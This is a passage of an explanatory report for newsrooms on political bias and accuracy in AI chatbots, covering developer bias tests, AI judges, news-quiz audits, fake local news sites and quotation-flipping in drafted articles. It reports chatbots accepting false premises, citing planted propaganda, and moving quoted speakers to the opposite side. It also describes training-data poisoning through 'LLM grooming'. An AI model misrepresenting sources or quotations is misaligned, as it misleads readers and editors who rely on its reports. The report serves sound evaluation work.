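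The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. That difference is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative questions are not closely matched. The two border questions, for example, differ in what they ask as well as in the side they take, so the liberal questions may simply have been more provocative.

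OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, an overall rate just under 0.01% could mean that nearly 1% of political responses were biased. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, complains that OpenAI never defines bias. The five faults amount to a working definition, but a narrow one, since four of them concern how the model treats the user or presents itself. Only one-sided coverage bears directly on whether a news story is slanted. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, although chatbots rely on search for recent news. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated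 in October, refers to the 2025 test and gives no new scores.

### Developers as their own examiners

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote its own definition of fairness, questions and grading instructions, and used its own model as the main grader. Both companies also have a stake in the result. Schaul notes that President Trump and other conservatives have accused chatbots of bias against them, and that Trump signed an executive order stating that these systems must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

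Developers train their models towards the same idea of fairness that they test for. Anthropic, for example, rewards its models in training for traits such as discussing politics objectively and explaining different perspectives. Rising scores may therefore reflect real improvement in the measured behaviour but provide little evidence about other kinds of slant.

There are reasons to take the companies' results seriously. Anthropic ranked two competitors' models above its own and released its materials for others to check. It also had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and GPT-5's even-handedness scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86 with Claude's. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, or in which one side got clearly stronger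 arguments. Claude graded such pairs as failing. Claude's stricter standard is better for a newsroom, because a reporter who asks for an argument is not helped by a remark that the issue is complex.

The Post's result for ChatGPT and GPT-5's much better 89% on Anthropic's test can both be accurate, because the tests measure different things. Paired prompts usually name the side the user wants, so a model passes by arguing well for either side on request. The Post asked about an issue without requesting one side and looked at which arguments the model offered. A model that does well on paired prompts can still give only left-leaning arguments when nobody has specified a side. The paired test is more relevant to drafting a pair of opposing columns, and the Post's test is more relevant to a chatbot that answers readers' questions.

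### Ratings by people of different parties

Readers can also judge slant directly. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which people rated models' answers on contentious topics. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. Republicans' own politics might explain why they saw it, but Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to agree. The researchers also found that prompting many of the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted.

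A newsroom can run a small version of this test. It would collect perhaps 50 answers, remove the names of the models, and ask people from each party to rate every answer without seeing anyone else's ratings. It would first examine the answers that both groups place on the same side. If each group thinks an answer is tilted against it, the answer may be fair or it may be bad.

Perceived slant is different from inaccuracy, though. In the immigration example, a rater who trusts the senator's figure of five million may see bias in an answer that gives the budget office's estimate. Raters from both parties can also overlook slant by omission, because they won't notice that a fact is missing if they have never heard of it. Someone who knows the subject has to check the facts separately.

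### How reliable AI judges are

Human rating is slow, so testers do most of the scoring with an AI judge, a language model that rates other models' output. These judges are consistent, but their scores can still be wrong.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when grading even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar exercise. Because most pairs pass, two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and equals (*p*o − *p*e)/(1 − *p*e), where *p*o is the observed agreement and *p*e is the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55, which it calls moderate. With observed agreement of 0.92, this implies chance agreement of about 0.82, so the graders' agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect.

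AI judges look less reliable when compared with careful human work. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. The researchers developed their own categories of framing and labelled the articles by hand, partly because a model may already have seen older public datasets in training. Human coders consistently outperformed the generative models, and smaller, older kinds of language model sometimes did too. The researchers always needed some human checking to decide which model to use. The study examined how articles framed a disease, so it does not measure how well a model detects party slant, but it is still a good reason to have people score a sample before trusting an AI judge with the rest.

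### Labelling articles and writing summaries to order

Kennedy and colleagues tested whether models can recognise a political slant in news and whether they can write with one. They used nine models, five commercial and four smaller open ones.

In the first part, each model read the headline and text of 12,000 articles and labelled each one left, centre or right. The articles came from a collection labelled by AllSides, an American company that rates the political lean of news outlets. Each label applied to a third of the articles, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time. Its kappa against the labels was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

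In the second part, the models summarised a separate set of 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens each. Each model summarised every article four times, with instructions to be faithful to the article, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled all the summaries without seeing the instructions. The table shows how often its label matched the requested slant.

| Model | Articles labelled correctly | Left summaries judged left | Centrist summaries judged centre | Right summaries judged right |
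|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.0% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| Grok 4 | 42.9% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40.8% | 24.9% | 91.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 39.6% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.3% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Phi 4 mini | 35.4% | 17.4% | 90.8% | 9.9% |
| Ministral 3 | 33.5% | 72.4% | 93.5% | 17.0% |

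Most errors in both parts were towards the centre. The commercial models labelled too many partisan articles as centrist, and when a summary meant to lean left or right missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it centre and rarely the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to safety training, though their experiment did not vary it. They suggest that Grok does better because xAI tries to avoid needless refusals.

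Every model was worse at writing right-leaning summaries than left-leaning ones. Suppose an editor asks GPT-5 for two short summaries of the immigration debate, one for each side, to print side by side. Going by these results, the left summary would be recognisably left-leaning about 89% of the time, and the right summary would be recognisably right-leaning about 61% of the time. Readers would often see a pointed case from the left beside a mild one from the right. A tendency towards the centre can therefore produce a slant when it weakens one side more than the other.

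Some of this may come from the judge. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the nine models tested, matched only 47% of the labels in the first part, and also tended to choose the centre, so it will miss some right-leaning summaries and label summaries centrist too readily. But it recognised 83% of Grok's right-leaning summaries, so it can identify a right-leaning slant when the text is clear enough. The differences between models are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

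The results for faithful summaries need the same caution. Summaries by the best model, Grok 4, received the same label as the original article only 44% of the time. But even a perfect summary might not have scored much higher, because Gemini matched only 47% of the labels when it read the full articles. The low score may therefore not mean that summarising removes most of an article's politics. Kennedy and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that ordinary articles are less pointed than summaries written to be partisan.

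The labels are uncertain too. Kennedy and colleagues treat them as a practical reference and do not claim they are true, but do not explain whether someone judged each article separately or whether the label came from the outlet's general reputation. If the labels came from reputation, a plain report of a vote in a conservative newspaper would count as right-leaning, and a model that reasonably called it centrist would be marked wrong. Apart from DeepSeek, the commercial models largely agreed with one another but matched the labels less than half the time. Either the models make the same mistakes or many of the labels do not describe the text, and the experiment cannot show which.

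A newsroom should not use any of these models to certify that an article is balanced, because a "centre" label is very weak evidence when the model overuses it.

### Reporting both the direction and the rate of failure

Whichever test a newsroom chooses, it has to interpret the failures. Suppose it scores 200 answers from a model it is considering, Model A, and 12 fail by favouring the left and 3 by favouring the right. The failures lean left by 4 to 1, which sounds alarming, even though 92.5% of the answers passed. Neither figure is enough on its own, as two other invented models show.

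| Model | Leftward failures | Rightward failures | Ratio | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 4 to 1 | 92.5% |
| B | 120 | 30 | 4 to 1 | 25% |
| C | 8 | 7 | About 1 to 1 | 92.5% |

A report should give both the ratio and the pass rate. On the ratio alone, Model A looks as bad as Model B, which fails three answers in four, and on the pass rate alone it looks the same as Model C, whose failures have no clear direction. An editor could reasonably use A or C with supervision, but should check A's answers more closely for leftward slant.

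The same ratio is also stronger evidence of slant when there are more failures. If each failure were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen about 3.5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for Model A. With only five failures, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen 37.5% of the time and would mean very little. The failure rate is uncertain too, since a measured rate of 7.5% over 200 answers is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 12%.

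These calculations assume the failures are independent, which editors can check by reading all 15. If nine of the twelve leftward failures concern immigration, the model may have a problem with that subject rather than a general tilt. The newsroom could then use it for budget stories but not for stories about the immigration bill.

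## Finding current facts and reliable political sources

A model that treats both parties fairly will still misreport a vote if it relies on the wrong article. Search results may be out of date, cover a different event, or come from a campaign posing as a newspaper.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose that on the morning after the invented Senate vote, a reader asks a chatbot, "Did the immigration bill pass?" The chatbot must first decide whether to search the web. If it doesn't, it may describe an earlier bill. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots with built-in search and left this decision to each chatbot, as most users would (see the paper's appendix).

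If the model searches, it rewrites the question as one or more queries. The reader did not name the country, the chamber or the date, so the model has to supply them, because a vague query could return any immigration bill from the past ten years. The search engine's ranking largely determines which pages reach the model. If the system passes on only extracts, the model may not receive a sentence near the end of an article, such as a reminder that the lower house has yet to vote.

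The finished answer usually includes links, but a linked page may not support the sentence next to it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. About one in nine factual claims in them lacked support in the cited sources. Most of those claims had no citation, and a small fraction were made up.

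### The Stanford audit

The most detailed test of this process is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the study Stanford HAI summarised. For 14 days in February 2026, the team collected the day's top 15 articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and Afrique, which publishes in French. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in that service's language, about details such as a figure, a quotation or a place. Six chatbots with web search each answered all 2,100 questions, for a total of 12,600 answers.

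Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. In a similar 2022 test, the best systems with search scored about 60%, although that test used weekly news quizzes.

Readers would probably see more errors than these scores suggest. The chatbots chose from five options for each question. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The researchers also included the date in each question, which few readers do. The questions covered general news, including road accidents and cricket, so the scores do not measure accuracy on politics. The researchers tested models available in February 2026, and newer ones may do better.

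Much of this accuracy came from search. When the researchers switched it off for the US & Canada questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the models could still answer many questions from their training.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. The examples in the table are invented and use the Senate bill.

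| Kind of error | Share of wrong answers | How it might look |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search finds no report of Tuesday's vote, and the model guesses |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The search finds a report of an earlier committee vote, and the model gives that count |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model has the right count, but the scoring software cannot read its answer |
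| Inference override | 8.2% | The article mentions six opposition votes in favour, but the model still calls it a party-line vote |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model credits the budget office's estimate to a senator who quoted it |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model takes the 52 votes for the bill as votes against it |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model gives the article's publication date as the date of the vote |
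| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model leaves out that the lower house must still agree |

All three models agreed on the category for only 54.5% of the errors, so the shares are approximate. The formatting errors come from the test, so a reader would never see them. The errors at the bottom of the table are rare but matter a lot in political news, where "proposed" and "enacted" mean different things.

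Some cases of source divergence are disagreements between sources. One question was based on a BBC Hindi article that put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language industry sources give 10% to 12%. A model that answered 10% had reported its source faithfully, but the researchers marked it wrong because its answer didn't match the BBC article. Conflicting estimates are often part of the story in political reporting, and a good answer would give each one and say who made it.

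### Hindi and the sources a chatbot can reach

Every chatbot scored lowest in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The models could read and write Hindi well, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same broad subject. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

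Part of the gap also comes from the mix of stories, because BBC Hindi runs more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. Still, a reader who asks in Hindi about a state assembly vote has good reason to check a local paper.

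Publishers' rules also limit what a chatbot can find. The BBC prohibits AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, from using its site, and it has threatened legal action against companies that ignore this. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok's high rate is due more to looser compliance than to better search. A chatbot that follows the BBC's rule has to find the same facts elsewhere, and GPT-5 and Claude usually did.

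Other reliable outlets also restrict crawlers. In *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk*, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group describes its study of 153 American news and political sites. Centre-left and highly factual outlets had the strictest blocks, while conservative and less factual outlets blocked far less. The study concerns the collection of training text, so it does not measure what chatbots find when they search. But publishers that also block search crawlers leave more room in the results for pages whose owners want AI systems to find them.

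### Questions with a false premise

Readers also make mistakes in their questions. Someone might ask why every opposition senator voted against the immigration bill, when six of them voted for it. A good answer would correct the mistake before explaining the vote.

Suzgun and colleagues tested four chatbots on 100 English questions that each contained one false detail. One was about Project 2025, a conservative policy plan from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. It asked what share of the plan the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that answered 53% would attribute a progressive group's count to the Heritage Foundation.

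Each question had six options, including "Insufficient information to answer", which was the right choice when the premise was false. The researchers separately recorded whether the model flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning.

| Model | Chose the right option | Flagged the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
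| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. GPT-5's score of 19% is barely better than the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, and the model accepted the false detail in 64% of cases.

The multiple-choice format makes some of these results look worse than they are. In a chat, the most useful reply to the Project 2025 question would be that the figure is 53% but comes from a different group. In the test, a model could identify this error and still lose the point by picking 53%. The rate at which a model flags the false detail is therefore a better measure of its usefulness to readers, as long as the correction appears in the answer as well as in the reasoning. Gemini and Claude did best on that measure, and GPT-5 was still far behind.

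Chatbots did much better in a July 2026 test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. On average, the chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. The testers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one and one that assumed it was true, and asked six chatbots all 30. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

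Newer models may account for part of the difference, but the falsehoods were also easier to check. A search about the monastery can find reports of who shelled it, but nobody publishes a correction when one reader mistakes who produced a statistic. A reporter can avoid the problem by first asking a neutral question, such as how the opposition senators voted, and asking for reasons only after confirming the answer.

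### Partisan sites posing as local news

Sometimes a search finds a page that is on the right subject but unreliable. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NPR ran less than two weeks before the American midterm elections. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the description "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Its stated coverage area is Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

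The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive House race. They belong to a network of 37 sites, identified by the security firm VisionHeight, that mostly promote Democrats. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites, Huo reports. NPR could not find out who runs them. The House Democrats' campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement.

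About 40 responses from one chatbot are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the example shows how this kind of slant works. Every fact the Beacon published about McCann's plan could be true, and the comparison would still be slanted, because ChatGPT ranked the candidates by what it could find and somebody had published a set of pages about only one of them. An editor who checked each sentence of the answer against its source might find nothing wrong.

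Sites like these existed before chatbots. The Columbia Journalism Review describes Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 sites that look like local newspapers and rely heavily on automated stories. Critics call this "pink slime" journalism. Visitors to the Beacon can at least notice that every headline is about the same man, but people who read ChatGPT's answer see only the name of what sounds like a local paper.

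Campaigns have always tried to put their message where voters look, and writing clear web pages for chatbots to find is a reasonable way to do that. But Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher whom Huo interviewed, objects to pretending to be a news outlet. She thinks the sites should disclose who funds them, or at least that they are linked.

### Propaganda published for AI systems

Governments can use the same method on a much larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. The paper documents a large language model (LLM) whose developers removed the network's sites from its training data. The developers believe the network mainly aims to reach AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic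 researchers call "LLM grooming".

Planted articles could get into a chatbot's answers through its training text or through a search. *TildeOpen LLM*'s filter protects only the training text, so a chatbot built on the model could still find a Pravda page when it searches.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, designed some of them to get past safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a false claim in order to debunk it. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the disinformation and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

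The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, where the chatbots found little to cite besides Pravda. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 from questions the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. If the grooming theory were right, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, including those about famous claims.

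Alyukov and colleagues' criticism of the 33% figure is convincing, but their data do not rule out successful planting. A network that publishes nearly 10,000 articles a day will have a page on many subjects that nobody else covers, so data voids may be where planting works. Riddle, a website about Russian politics, similarly argues that the two sets of findings do not contradict each other. Lawfare describes disinformation as exploiting data voids, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target them. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that somebody could create a void on purpose.

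The fake local papers fit this account because a single House race gets little independent coverage, so a site with 16 stories about one candidate can become a leading source on him. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Waight and colleagues showed that adding scripted Chinese news to an open model's training text could change its answers, but it took thousands of articles. Eddie Yang, one of those researchers, stresses in Clark and Kiderra's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that a single document does not change a chatbot, but repeated, coordinated language becomes part of the model. No one has shown that the Pravda network has changed a commercial model this way. The evidence so far suggests that planted pages can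 affect answers on subjects with little coverage but seldom overturn facts that many outlets report.

Counts of state-controlled sources need careful reading because some of the citations may be legitimate. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a think tank's finding that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of answers on global conflicts, and News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) gives a figure of 35% for state-controlled sources in answers on foreign policy. A chatbot may cite a Russian state agency to report what the Russian government said, which is normal journalism if the answer names the agency and explains who controls it.

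The context of the citation matters more. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim. A third of these presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which is false balance even though the answers did not endorse the claim.

Readers may not be safer with an ordinary search engine. In NPR's test, the first page of search results failed to challenge false stories more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries above those results failed more often than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still contained useful context and links.

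### Safeguards for a newsroom

A newsroom can restrict its AI system to an approved list of sources. NewsGuard sells a chatbot that answers only from news sites its journalists have rated as generally reliable. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) offers some independent support for this approach. It tested 15 models, found that open web search improved their fact-checking only moderately, and concluded that they need material that people have selected.

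*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most sources cited by the assistants it examined were highly credible. A list of reliable sources is most useful for screening the rest, including imitations. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found models sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes. Software that compares a page's exact web address with the list will reject a lookalike, however convincing the page is.

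For the Senate bill, the list might include the Senate's voting record, the text of the bill, the budget office's report and a range of national and local newspapers. The newspapers should differ in their politics, because a list of sources can itself be slanted. In the fact-checking study, models with web search chose sources that leaned strongly liberal.

Lists of approved sources leave gaps, and the gaps are largest where planted pages do best. If no approved outlet has covered a House race, the system should tell the reporter before searching more widely. Gaps also appear when approved outlets block the system's crawler, which is a good reason to pay for access. Pew Research Center notes that NewsGuard plans to share its chatbot's revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites.

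A list also doesn't exclude old articles from reliable newspapers, so someone has to check dates. A report about Tuesday's vote needs at least one source from after the vote, and the system can discard anything earlier when it looks for the result. The editor should then compare each source's publication date with the date of the event it describes, because an article from Wednesday may quote a count from last month's committee vote, and a web page with a recent date may have had only a small update. Older articles can provide background, such as the history of the bill, if the report gives their dates.

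The third safeguard is a second source that got its information independently. Two newspapers that reprint the same agency report count as one source. NPR found that for each of the ten candidates promoted by the fake local papers, a second site published opinion articles about that candidate alone. A system that accepted any two websites would have treated the paper and the second site as confirming each other. The simplest solution is to check a vote against the official record, and a claim about a candidate's plan against the plan itself, along with the opponents' plans if the story compares them.

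Asking a chatbot to check again is worthwhile but does not replace a second source. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking it to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. But the chatbot may still rely on the same bad page. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, when the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI's warning that it had found no official confirmation did not appear until the sixth paragraph. Searching Le Point's website would have been a better check, because the magazine had never published the story.

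## Drafting a political article from quotations and opposing opinions

A reporter with accurate facts and genuine interviews can still end up with a misleading article if the model that drafts it changes what people said or favours one side. *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) tested for both problems by having seven models write 10,850 short news articles from sets of opposing opinions. The models put about a third of the people they quoted on the wrong side of the argument. However, the instructions encouraged the models to take sides, so that figure is a poor guide to what happens when a newsroom asks for a fair report.

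### Ten interviews for each article

The opinions came from paired left-leaning and right-leaning statements that Fulay and colleagues had used to test reward models. Yoo and Shin kept 31 topics, including abortion, taxation and immigration. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each statement as something a person might say in an interview, once bluntly and once indirectly. On abortion rights, the blunt right-leaning speaker says, "I strongly oppose abortion and support strict legal limits to protect life." The indirect one thinks society should do more for "those who cannot speak for themselves".

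For each article, the model received ten statements from speakers named Alex to Julia. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning speakers was 1 to 9, 3 to 7, 5 to 5, 7 to 3 or 9 to 1, and the speakers in a set were either all blunt or all indirect. Each model wrote five articles from each of the 310 resulting sets of interviews, for a total of 1,550 articles per model.

GPT-4o then scored the articles, with negative points for the left and positive points for the right. The headline and the overall narrative could each add −2, 0 or +2. Each person quoted in line with their real view added −1 or +1, and each person quoted with the opposite view added −3 or +3. An article counted as neutral only if its total was zero.

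When the ten opinions were evenly divided, the share of neutral articles ranged from 6.5% to 23.9% across models. The table lists each model's share and the main results from the rest of the study.

| Model | Chose the left statement in a preference test | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles | Neutral articles from evenly divided opinions | Quoted people who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
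| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 51.5% | 37.4% | 16.5% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49.4% | 47.3% | 6.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 48.6% | 46.5% | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 49.0% | 46.0% | 9.7% | 34.4% |
| Mistral Small | 49% | 51.3% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Mixtral | 73% | 47.6% | 41.2% | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 95% | 62.1% | 34.8% | 6.5% | 34.0% |

The neutral figures are percentages of the 310 articles each model wrote from evenly divided opinions, while the left and right figures are percentages of all 1,550. The last column is a percentage of the people quoted, so it does not mean that a third of the articles contained a false quotation.

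The strict scoring rule makes the neutral figures look worse than they are. An article with a neutral headline and narrative that accurately quotes two left-leaning speakers and one right-leaning speaker scores −1 and counts as left-leaning. No article that quotes an odd number of people can count as neutral, since each person adds an odd number of points and everything else adds an even number. But an article that presents one left-leaning speaker as right-leaning and one right-leaning speaker as left-leaning can score zero and count as neutral.

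The overall split between left and right is also a weak measure of fairness. Four of the five ratios were lopsided. A fair report of nine supporters and one opponent would normally quote more supporters, but it would count as biased under this scoring.

### Quotations that change sides

A stance-flipped quotation gives the speaker the opposite political view. Yoo and Shin give an example in which a right-leaning speaker called Hannah ends up supporting left-leaning policies. The table below shows a real statement from their dataset next to an invented flipped version.

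| Original statement | Flipped quotation (invented) |
|---|---|
| "I strongly oppose abortion and support strict legal limits to protect life." | "I strongly oppose strict legal limits on abortion." |

Every word in the flipped version except "on" is the speaker's own, so an editor who only roughly remembered the interview could easily miss the change.

The seven models' articles contained 29,818 quotations, and GPT-4o judged that 10,317 of them (35%) had switched between left-leaning and right-leaning. The share of articles affected was higher because most articles quoted more than one person. Depending on the model, 54% to 79% of left-leaning articles turned at least one right-leaning speaker into a left-leaning one, and 50% to 71% of right-leaning articles did the reverse.

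Yoo and Shin conclude that models flip quotations to strengthen the side an article takes. But some of the link between the flips and the article's side comes from the scoring. Moving a speaker to the left takes three points off the total, which can be enough to make the article count as left-leaning.

The models differed in whether they favoured the left when they flipped quotations. In DeepSeek's articles, 67% of the flips moved a speaker from right to left. For GPT-4o the figure was 52%, which is close enough to half that the lean could be due to chance.

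Some of the recorded flips may have causes other than a rewritten quotation. GPT-4o would record a flip if a model attributed Chloe's exact words to Hannah, who disagreed with her, or if GPT-3.5 had assigned a statement to the wrong side when it prepared the dataset. GPT-4o also had to place every quoted person on the left or the right, with no option for an unclear quotation. But vague wording is unlikely to be the main cause, because all seven models produced more flips from blunt statements than from indirect ones.

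Misattributing a quotation harms the speaker as much as rewriting it. In the immigration example, a reporter might interview an opposition senator who voted for the bill and one who voted against it. If the draft swaps their names, it misrepresents both senators even though every quoted word is genuine.

Published newspapers contain some quotations that appear to be machine-written, but they seem to be rare. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used detection software to analyse quotations in 30,462 articles. In 403 articles, the software labelled both the narrative and at least one quotation as AI-generated. Some of those quotations may be real statements that a press office wrote with a chatbot. The software would also miss a human sentence in which a model had changed only a word or two.

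### When one side is outnumbered

Yoo and Shin also measured whether a model keeps writing for one side when most of the interviews go the other way. Their score is the difference between two probabilities:

P(left-leaning article, when left-leaning speakers are the minority) − P(right-leaning article, when right-leaning speakers are the minority)

Suppose a model writes left-leaning articles 40% of the time when the left is outnumbered, but right-leaning articles only 15% of the time when the right is outnumbered. Its score is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.254, GPT-3.5 scored 0.161 and Mistral Small scored 0.071. The remaining four models scored too close to zero for a firm conclusion. The DeepSeek model is a Qwen 32B model that DeepSeek trained further. Qwen's own 32B version scored only 0.025, so the further training probably caused the higher score.

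GPT-4o scored −0.008. A score near zero means that the model treats an outnumbered left and an outnumbered right about the same. The paper takes this as a sign that the model went along with the majority, but the score is not enough to show that. A model that ignored the interviews and chose a side at random would also score zero, because both probabilities would be 50%.

A high score suggests that a newsroom using the model may get stories wrong when one side has more sources or better-supported ones. If eight of ten economists interviewed about the immigration bill expect it to raise tax revenue, the article should reflect that. A model that accurately reflects a left-leaning majority but understates a right-leaning one will misreport this kind of story whenever most sources lean right.

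### Why a preference test does not predict articles

Before the writing task, Yoo and Shin gave each model 1,116 pairs of statements and asked which one it agreed with, found more persuasive or would vote for. GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement 98% of the time, yet 47.3% of its articles leaned right. Mistral Small chose left- and right-leaning statements almost equally often, but still wrote about as many left-leaning articles as GPT-3.5, which had chosen the left-leaning statement 92% of the time. Across the seven models, the correlation between how often a model chose the left-leaning statement and its share of left-leaning articles was only about 0.15.

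The difference between the tasks explains much of this. In the preference test, the model can rely only on its own tendencies. When it drafts an article, it also has ten interviews, which were evenly divided between left and right across the experiment. A model that mostly followed the interviews would write roughly equal numbers of articles for each side, whatever it preferred.

Something similar happens when models edit text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) compared the opinions models stated on a topic with the slant they added when improving people's social media posts, and found a moderate correlation of 0.41. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but made people's posts less favourable to it.

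A newsroom choosing a model to draft articles should therefore give little weight to political quizzes and test the model on drafting. The quizzes may be more informative about a chatbot that answers political questions without source material, since that use is closer to the quiz conditions.

### What the instructions asked for

The biggest problem with Yoo and Shin's experiment is the prompt. It told the model to act as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage" and to aim for "engaging, persuasive, or even polarizing articles". It also allowed the model to leave out interviews that did not suit its view. A low share of neutral articles is the expected result of these instructions. The paper concludes that asking for neutrality is not enough to remove a model's slant, but none of its prompts asked for it.

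The instructions about quotations conflicted too. The model had to quote word for word, mark any paraphrase clearly and never present altered text as a direct quotation, but the same prompt let it "rewrite statements to fit your stance". A model that put altered words in quotation marks still broke a clear rule, but few editors would give a reporter both instructions.

Yoo and Shin acknowledge that the role they gave the models may have affected the results, but argue that it cannot be the main cause, because the models would then have behaved almost identically. However, six of the seven models changed the side of between 33.2% and 35.6% of the people they quoted. Such similar rates are easier to explain by something the models shared, such as the prompt or the judge, than by a separate political tendency in each model.

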